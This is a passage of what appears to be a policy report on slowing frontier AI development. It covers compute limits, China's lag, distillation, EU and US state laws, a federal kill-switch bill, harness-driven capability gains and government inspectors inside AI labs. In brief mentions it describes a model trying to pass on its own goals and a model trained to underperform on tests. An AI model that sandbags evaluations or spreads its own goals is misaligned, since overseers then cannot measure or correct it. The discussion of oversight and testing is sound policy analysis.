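A limit on risk, unlike a limit on chips, would give a company reason to switch to a safer method that needs ten times as much computing power, or to withdraw a model it caught trying to pass on its own goals. The company could also go faster when it had good evidence that this was safe.

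All this depends on the assessors' ability to quantify something that has never happened. The group notes that METR's existing risk report contains no such numbers. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A government could also use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to expose than a false count of chips. Assessors who look only a short way ahead might not reward safety research that takes years to produce results.

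### What would get through

Efficiency gains are the hardest source of continued progress to stop. If researchers found a way to train and run models with half the computing power, the 50,000 chips left for private research could do as much as 100,000 do now. Some of these gains, like those from the NanoGPT speedrun, can be found with very little hardware.

A company with a few months' warning could prepare for a pause by generating synthetic text and large numbers of practice attempts for reinforcement learning. Practice attempts become less useful as the model changes, so this would probably speed up only the first stage of training afterwards.

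The plan would also barely restrict outsiders' work on harnesses. A customer could spend $20 on an automated harness search, or build an agent that does AI research, and the developer could count the computing power used toward its 70%. Moving chips from research to customers might make such experiments cheaper. Start-ups could keep training published models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, unless the government counted them as frontier companies. The frontier companies could then copy whatever their customers published.

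The group hopes capability measurements would show when the rules were too loose. Evaluators would test internal models with an index such as the ECI, perhaps with more weight on AI research. If a company trained a model to do badly on purpose, evaluators could fine-tune it on research tasks to reveal its real ability, and AI auditors could search the company's records for signs of such training.

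These tests would catch some leaks late and miss others. Stockpiled data doesn't affect any score until a company trains a model on it. A cheaper way to run a model leaves its score unchanged unless the test fixes the budget in dollars. A harness that a customer writes for a released model would not appear in tests of the developer's internal models. Evaluators could catch more by retesting released models every few months with the best public harness and at several budgets. But if a customer's harness raised the score, cutting the developer's research share would not lower it.

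This matters less to the AI Futures Project than it would to someone worried about jobs or hacking, because the group is most afraid of AI systems rapidly building their successors inside a few companies. A customer with a good harness and an ordinary budget can't use AI to build successors on the same scale.

### How long China would take to catch up

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are 4 to 8 months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies would have fewer American models and methods to learn from. This implies that China would take a year to make 4 to 8 months of progress, which is a third to two-thirds of its present speed.

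Other estimates of the gap are similar. In November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put it at "several months or more". Developers keep their strongest models private, so the real gap could be different.

The American advantage in chips is larger. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) puts it at about nine to one. Parrack thinks the chip advantage matters more than a few months' lead in models. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with part of its chips and use the rest for safety,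 security and customers.

For the company with a million chips, this argument supports a milder rule than the AI Futures Project's. Its Chinese counterpart would have about 286,000 chips. If it used half of them for research, it would have 143,000 research chips, compared with the American company's 50,000, or 100,000 counting the spillover from safety work. By Parrack's conversion, the Chinese company would do research 20% to 70% faster. With only the 70% minimum for customers, the American company would have 300,000 chips for research, about twice as many as the Chinese company. Adding the 25% minimum for safety research would therefore give the Chinese company the advantage in research speed, though the American company would start ahead and its AI researchers would be better at first.

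The nine-month rule has a similar problem. If American companies lead by only 4 to 8 months, a nine-month-old American model is probably a little worse than the best Chinese one. Chinese companies would then have better AI for doing research than American companies were allowed to use. Their AI might be better still if they could get access to the newest American models, which would be on sale to the public. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than the American lead.

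Parrack adds that going slower may delay a company less than it seems. He says that by October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slower company that avoided such accidents might finish almost as soon.

### What slower American models would leave to copy

Distillation is the main reason to think a slowdown in one country could slow both. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes Chinese companies opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who said Chinese companies distil to avoid building their own supply of training data. Anthropic sells some of these models and wants distillation banned, so it has an interest in making the practice look important.

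Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The essay *America First* argues that if most of that progress comes from distillation, slowing American models might work nearly as well as a treaty, and much sooner. By its own account, its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also credits Chinese researchers with techniques that American companies now use. The essay proposes estimating how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

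American companies could delay their public models and keep improving their private ones at full speed. This would preserve the American lead and leave less to distil, because copying depends on what the companies release. It would not slow automated research, though, and the danger that the AI Futures Project fears comes from what the companies build, whether or not they release it.

China could also get the private models by stealing them. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. If so, a company that races to superhuman AI may be building it for both countries. Slowing research while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Parrack agrees, and thinks companies would probably need the government's help to secure themselves.

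The better the United States gets at stopping Chinese companies from copying its models through distillation, the less those companies depend on American models, and the less an American pause would hold them back. Blocking distillation would give the United States a longer lead to begin with, but the AI Futures Project, in counting on a year, assumes that China still relies heavily on American work.

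### The case against spending the lead

Anthropic's paper, published in May, describes two possible situations in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American company makes a big advance that year, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to work faster in its economy, its army and its hacking operations. Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap Chinese models around the world.

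The paper gives an example of why being first matters. If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic did, the Chinese government would have been first to use a system that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack.

Anthropic warns that when two countries are close in AI development, companies feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments hesitate to require them. This is a problem for a plan that uses up the lead, because a country that slowed down until its rival had nearly caught up would reach the most dangerous stage in a close race. By September, Anthropic's chief executive nevertheless thought a slowdown was necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

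Other critics think the US lead is too valuable to risk. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, contrasts AI with the nuclear arms race, in which a country that fell behind could always build more missiles. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up, because its rival's better models will keep improving faster. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes a similar argument.

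Brose's argument is a good reason not to let China pull ahead, but a weaker reason for the United States to rush while it still leads. The AI Futures Project would have American companies speed up again if China came close to overtaking them, which they could do quickly by reassigning chips that had been serving customers. But the government would need to know how good China's unreleased models were. If it misjudged the gap by six months, the United States could lose most of its lead before the government noticed, and by Brose's reasoning might not regain it.

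The critics have had more influence in Washington. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Two weeks later, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

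The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe. But the Chinese experts quoted in Qi's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times think that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't both aim to contain China. Still, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

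### Buying time with export controls

The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing China, and it doesn't need China's agreement for that either. American companies design the best AI chips, and the US government restricts sales to China of both the chips and the machines that make them. Analysts at the think tank CNAS (July 2025) expected these controls to widen the gap in AI capability if technical trends held. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

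The controls have gaps. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They can do this because the law covers the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

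Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, compares the effect of these gaps with the cost of safety laws. It uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026:

| Situation | American additions compared with Chinese |
|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 times |
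| Controls with smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times |
| Direct sales of advanced chips to China | about 2 times |

The safety laws then under discussion would add perhaps 1% or 2% to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. That is a good argument against politicians who oppose safety laws because of China but would sell China advanced chips. It doesn't show that the AI Futures Project's plan would have as small an effect. Those laws mostly required companies to test models and disclose information, while the plan's minimum shares could take away most of the chips a company uses for research.

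Chip controls also work slowly. Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, and a ban on new ones hurts them more each year as American companies expand. A government that wanted extra time in 2028 would have to tighten the rules well before then. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Like a freeze at home, chip controls would do little to slow work on harnesses and only partly restrain work on better training methods.

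Tighter controls could make it harder to get China to join a slowdown, because they support the view that the United States only wants to hold China back. Anthropic instead expects China to be more willing to negotiate about safety when it is far behind. Neither prediction has had a real test.

### Setting thresholds before slowing down

In its response to the employees' letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes preparing for a slowdown now but beginning one only if automated AI research became dangerous. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or making AI and the rest of society safer.

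IFP would move resources to much the same areas as the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would, but it doesn't propose any percentages. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, to work with the companies on guidelines for the thresholds, the human oversight required, and how to move resources without ruining the companies. IFP would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies. It doesn't yet ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines.

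IFP is more cautious because it thinks the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggested progress had sped up with its Mythos models, but as of August Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. Full automation of AI research might only keep progress at its present rate. IFP also puts more weight on the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, and says research under its kind of slowdown could still be much faster than today's.

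It therefore favors measures that would be useful even if the danger never appeared. Seven of its 23 recommendations would extend the American lead. These include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights. Another is for intelligence agencies to watch Chinese AI development more closely, which would help the United States know when to speed up again.

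Under IFP's plan, better harnesses written by customers would mostly count as a success, because one of the plan's aims is to spread the use of existing models. The plan also asks companies to publish how much of their progress comes from each source, including pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation and scaffolding. These figures would show whether harnesses were speeding up a company's own research, which a single capability score can't. But IFP wants this disclosure to be voluntary, and companies have so far kept most such figures secret.

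The biggest risk in waiting for a threshold is that the threshold comes too late. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. IFP asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities kept growing exponentially. Its guidelines would only have the government consider moving resources once a company crossed a threshold, so policymakers would spend some of that time deciding whether to act.

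## Laws that attach duties to the trained model

The European Union and three American states have laws on frontier AI. These laws make companies assess and disclose the risks of their models, but none limits the size of a training run or how often a company may release a better model. On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of the state laws asked the AI companies to negotiate a separate pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) says that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, and that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

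The existing laws still matter for a slowdown, because a stricter law would probably reuse their definitions. Under these laws, who has duties depends mainly on how much computing power went into training a model. That test works poorly when a firm makes a finished model more capable without training it further.

### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then:

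- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will
- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the risks from the model's development, release and use
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

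Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. For models already on the EU market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

A company can try to show that its model is weaker than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's interpretation of the Act, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their total training compute before the main pretraining run begins, so the Commission may hear about a large run before it starts. That would help a government that wanted to pace AI, but the company doesn't need the Commission's approval to go ahead.

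The threshold dates from 2023. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for that year. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Raising it would spare companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A single threshold therefore can't both rise with the frontier and cover every model that could do what worried legislators in 2023.

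### Who answers for a modified model

A developer remains responsible for what it does to its model after pretraining. In the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the Commission treats everything from the start of the main pretraining run to the model's use by customers as one lifecycle. The developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it throughout.

Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its original training compute, it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold. The threshold is a proportion because larger models take more compute to train on the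 same amount of extra text.

When the Commission wrote this rule, it thought few modifications would reach the limit. But Cursor's own training took 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5. That share is 5.7 times the compute used to train the original model and 17 times the limit. If the Commission counted compute the same way, Cursor would have a developer's duties for any version it sold in the EU.

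The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Three state laws built on one template

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

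All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds to an earlier model. Most duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets out, such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

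These internal summaries are the part of the state laws most relevant to concerns about automated AI research. Officials could learn from them that a company's own use of its models was becoming dangerous. But the company makes the assessment, and the law gives officials no power to stop that use.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mainly requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The company doesn't have to show that its models are safe. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit of whether the company complies with the law.

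A limit of 10^26 FLOP may already be too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that, so if the company counts compute as the laws do, those models are not frontier models in any of the three states. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the limit, but the main duties apply only to models above it.

California has a procedure for correcting this. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. A definition based on capability would do badly on the first criterion, because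 a company can plan how much compute to use but can only forecast how capable the model will be.

### A federal bill on shutting systems down

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced a bill that would require companies to be able to switch off powerful AI systems. The bill is not meant to slow AI. Moran said in the announcement from Lieu's office that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should."

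The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. Its duties would fall on companies that operate such a system, or a larger system that incorporates one, if they offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would need the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers, and ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

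At an illustrative $2 per GPU hour, the $100 million buys 50 million hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is very roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the states' limit. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more FLOP, so the threshold will rise in FLOP terms without any change to the law. The Secretary could correct this in a yearly update of the definitions. The bill also doesn't specify whether experiments count as part of a system's development. For a company that uses most of its research compute on experiments, this could matter more than the exact price of computing.

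A company has duties only if it makes the technology available to others, so the bill might not cover automated AI research on an unreleased model.

By 19 October the bill had 12 cosponsors from both parties but was still in committee and had not had a vote, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. It will expire in January with the current Congress unless it passes first.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status in December 2026 |
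|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | None | Without undue delay | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for most duties | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for most duties | 72 hours | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for most duties | 72 hours | Begins 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
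| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing | $500 million from the technology | 15 days | In committee |

### A dangerous harness from a firm that trains nothing

Suppose a firm with ten employees and $3 million in revenue rents access to a frontier model. Using no training compute, the firm writes a harness that lets the model turn 60% of software flaws into working attacks, up from 20%. It sells this system to security companies in Europe and the United States. The model's developer is a large company, and the model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so every law in the table would apply to it.

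In the EU, the firm is almost certainly not responsible for the model, because it has used none of the compute that the one-third test measures. It also hasn't changed the model itself, although a lawyer could point out that the test is only a rough guide and that the system's capabilities have changed significantly. The firm is probably the provider of an AI *system*, a separate category whose duties depend mostly on what the system is for. The Act has strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May (Mayer Brown, 2026). A tool for testing software security doesn't clearly belong to any of the high-risk categories.

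In the EU, the model's developer must assess systemic risk continuously, so once it learns of the harness, it should find out what its model can now do. It must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, which suggests that it should have tested with a strong harness before release. A test with a bare prompt and one tool would be hard to defend if customers were using something much better.

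In the three states, the firm has no duties because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The developer's duties hardly change. It must publish a new transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but a customer's harness doesn't count as either. The laws don't specify which harness or token budget the developer must use in its tests, or require it to repeat them when a better harness appears. The developer makes those choices in its own framework. If it promised in the framework to retest, it would have to do so. In New York, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

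If a criminal used the system in an attack, the developer might not have to report it. For most incidents, the state laws require a report only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if damage exceeds $1 billion. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person closely supervised could fall outside the definition. The laws also exclude harm from a model "in combination with other software", but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The developer could hardly use that exclusion here, because the model does most of the system's work.

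The federal bill comes closest to covering the firm, since it includes companies that operate systems built on someone else's model. But the firm earns less than 1% of the required revenue. The developer would have to be able to suspend the firm's account if the developer or the government thought the firm's use of the model broke the law or risked a serious incident. The government could order a shutdown only after an incident. One kind of incident is conduct that was "unintended by a developer or operator" and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It isn't clear whether a deliberate attack by a customer would qualify.

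If the firm used a model with published weights on its own chips, nobody could suspend its account. If it used a hosted model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the main duties in the state laws would not apply to that model.

An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took more account of changes after training. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill defined "derivatives" of a covered model to include copies with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning. That definition might have included a model in a new harness.

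### Why tests before release miss some abilities

In a paper of June 2026, Goemans and colleagues call improvements like the firm's "non-model gains", meaning gains in capability that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training. They describe three sources:

- **Inference:** someone gives the model more computation when it runs.
- **Systems:** someone adds tools, better instructions, a harness or several cooperating agents, or fine-tunes the model for a narrow job.
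- **Assets:** someone gives the model access to restricted things that its developer doesn't have, such as classified data, special hardware or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

One product can combine several of these. An agent that searches for software flaws may depend on a good harness to recognise them and on a lot of inference compute to check thousands of files. One of the paper's examples is Big Sleep, which Google built by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. The paper also mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Claude Code in autumn 2025.

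Before release, a developer can test a model only with the harnesses and budgets it thinks of and can afford. Customers then have months or years to find better ones. Restricted assets are even harder to account for. The paper cites a finding that specialised data can be worth as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute, but a developer can't measure the effect of data it isn't allowed to see.

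Goemans and colleagues expect this problem to grow. Robots give models physical abilities, and future models may keep learning after release, so a model could change after passing its tests. Many agents could also together cause trouble that no test of a single model would reveal, for example by all making the same mistake in a financial market.

### Testing again, and sharing the duties

Some of the paper's remedies would improve model testing. Developers could test what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than look for the most it could ever do, which nobody can establish. For the example above, they might test what a ten-person firm could achieve with $50,000 and three months. They could work with other developers and outside testers to build stronger harnesses, and with national security agencies to include restricted assets in the tests.

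Developers could also keep testing models after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques and then repeating the tests for dangerous abilities. They note that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires some monitoring of models on the market. If a developer retested every three months and new harnesses appeared at random times, a dangerous one would be in use for about six weeks on average before the next test. The developer could then add safeguards or restrict access if it hosted the model, but could only warn people if it had published the weights.

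Forecasts might shorten the delay. The effect of more inference compute follows fairly regular trends, so a developer can estimate what a larger budget would do. Harness improvements are harder to predict, and Goemans and colleagues don't think forecasts are reliable enough yet to influence safety decisions much.

Other remedies would place duties on more people. The law could require a company to run its own safety tests if its system is much more capable than the model inside it, especially if the system is for coding, hacking or AI research. This would cover the ten-person firm. But most companies that build on AI models don't add dangerous abilities, and a regulator would have to find the few that do.

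Rules could also apply to an organisation as a whole. It might have to review any product that lets a model reason for much longer than usual, or any harness that unlocks an unexpected ability. These rules suit large companies best and don't work well for open models with many contributors. A licence requirement could also protect established companies from competition.

The paper suggests limits on what autonomous agents can access, identifiers that let people trace an action to a particular agent, and tests of how groups of agents behave. It also discusses monitoring by cloud providers, which has the difficulties described earlier.

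Because some dangerous uses will get past all of this, Goemans and colleagues want society to be harder to harm. This kind of defence doesn't require anyone to find the harness first. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which would obstruct a would-be bioterrorist whatever model or harness had helped with the plan.

### Does the base model still set the limit?

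One objection that Goemans and colleagues answer is that harnesses and extra computing change little because the base model limits what they can achieve. On this view, regulators should concentrate on models at or near the frontier, because Big Sleep and other impressive systems used them. Goemans and colleagues accept that frontier models may still set the upper limit, but reply that cheaper and smaller models are becoming capable enough for more people to do dangerous things with them.

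This is a good reply to someone worried about misuse. The harness experiments partly support it, but small models made their largest gains on repetitive office work, and dangerous tasks may not show the same pattern. The reply is less useful to someone who mainly fears the most capable systems, because it includes the concession that better models are what raise the upper limit.

Even if every ability ultimately comes from the base model, the limits of those abilities may be unknown. A tester with a small token budget would have badly underestimated the best models in AISI's simulated network attack. Rules about models depend on knowing what the models can do, which requires strong harnesses, large budgets and repeated tests.

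The other objection is that the alternatives won't work. There are too many system builders to supervise, rules for organisations can turn into box-ticking, and cloud monitoring has serious legal and technical problems. Trying everything at once could also overstretch regulators. Goemans and colleagues reply that they don't expect all of their proposals to be ready now, and that it is prudent to prepare before rules about models have clearly failed.

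That reply justifies research and trials, but it doesn't justify new legal duties for thousands of companies, and it gives a legislator no order of priority. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies shared the duties that now fall on model developers. The paper doesn't propose relaxing those duties, however.

Repeated testing is the easiest of the proposals to defend. Only a few companies would have to do it, they already have the models and the test equipment, and EU law already goes some way toward requiring it. The American states could add it by requiring a new risk assessment whenever a public harness substantially improved a frontier model's results on a dangerous task.

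Duties on system builders are harder to design. A revenue threshold like the one in the Kill Switch bill keeps the number of covered companies manageable but exempts the ten-person firm. A threshold based on what the system can do would cover that firm, but the firm would have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law applied to it. A lighter rule might require a firm to tell the model's developer if its own tests showed a large improvement at something like hacking. The ten-person firm would already have that result, since it could hardly sell its harness without measuring how well it worked.

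## Inspectors inside AI companies

The laws on frontier models rely on companies to describe their own work, so a regulator in California or Brussels will usually hear about an internal experiment only if the company mentions it. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose putting government inspectors inside the companies, an approach they call whole-lab inspection. Both are researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and they published the proposal about a week after the employees' letter.

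Choussat and Khoja agree with sceptics that the tools for checking chips without exposing secrets aren't ready, but they think human inspectors could verify a slowdown agreement with China in the meantime. The sceptics think nobody could verify such an agreement, because governments would reject monitoring that exposed their companies' secrets, and a hostile state could still defeat the tools.

### What inspectors would see and enforce

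Inspectors could read a company's code, internal messages, work logs and records of computing use, but not change them. They could also walk around its offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question the staff. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see.

The companies already keep most of these records. They log their experiments and computing jobs, and according to Choussat and Khoja, most companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Nobody could read all of these records, so inspectors would have AI agents search them and pick out what deserves a closer look.

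With this access, governments could enforce limits that are very hard to check from outside:

- To restrict autonomous AI research, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and find out whether they serve to make models more capable. They could also limit how long agents work without a person, and forbid AI systems to start training runs or approve releases.
- To restrict post-training, they would measure how much more capable and efficient it made a model. If the gain was too large, they could block the model's release or ban the training environments behind it. They could also read the training data to see which skills it targets, and allow only some, such as safety or medicine.
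- To restrict internal inference, they would track how much computing power a company spends on running its own models. A company that put thousands of AI researchers to work would show up here.

A limit on post-training would cover progress like OpenAI's between GPT-4o and o3, which a cap on pretraining loss would miss. But to measure the gain, an inspector would have to choose a harness and a token budget, and AISI's tests showed how much the budget can change a result.

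### Starting in one country

The United States could begin by placing inspectors in its own AI companies. Choussat and Khoja expect that a political shock could make this possible quickly. The inspectors could then enforce whatever limits Congress chose, including the minimum shares of computing power in the AI Futures Project's plan.

The government would then propose that the US and China place inspectors in each other's AI companies. Choussat and Khoja think China would have a strong incentive to accept, because mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or rogue agents would hurt both countries wherever they began. Their argument assumes both governments believe in these dangers, but President Trump is sceptical of them.

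Each country would also want to know that the other had no secret laboratory. Choussat and Khoja would require the leading chip producers to hand over records of what they made and sold. Inspectors would compare these totals with the chips at declared sites, and check further with satellite images and electricity data. If one country refused access, Choussat and Khoja think the other could still slow the refusing country's AI progress through export controls or sabotage. That would be much more dangerous than inspection, and could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

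### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades visiting each other's military bases to count warheads. They argue that if that was possible, inspectors can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

Arms control treaties are good evidence that rivals will accept intrusive checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes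 x-ray them.

But those inspectors could not enter the factories or the trucks. The treaties let each side count the other's weapons without learning how to build them. An inspector who reads an AI company's experiment logs learns the company's methods. Counting weapons is also simpler than deciding whether a piece of code is forbidden research.

The comparison works better for large projects than for small ones. A large computing cluster is a bit like a missile base, since it stays in one place and a government can set a numerical limit on it. Small experiments are more like underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 test ban treaty left out because they were hard to detect. Negotiators could likewise leave out small AI experiments and start with large training runs, but a good deal of low-compute progress would continue.

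Domestic regulation offers a closer parallel to permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. But these inspectors work for the plant's own government, so they are a precedent only for a government inspecting whole labs in its own country.

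### An agreement that also restricts research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares also works. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. They have drafted a full agreement, with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
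|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 16 connected Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in declared facilities open to inspection |

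The ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the ban would allow. Companies could still run existing models in monitored data centres. Few people could do much forbidden training on unmonitored chips, because sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

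As methods improve, training a model to a given capability takes less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without permission. The government would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

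If a cap slowed the improvement to 1.9-fold a year, Forethought's figure for constant compute, the same fall would take about seven years. But Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

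They therefore want to restrict research on:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase capability or reduce the computing needed
- training methods that work outside monitored facilities or get round the limits
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- the manufacture of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities.

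#### How the members would find violations

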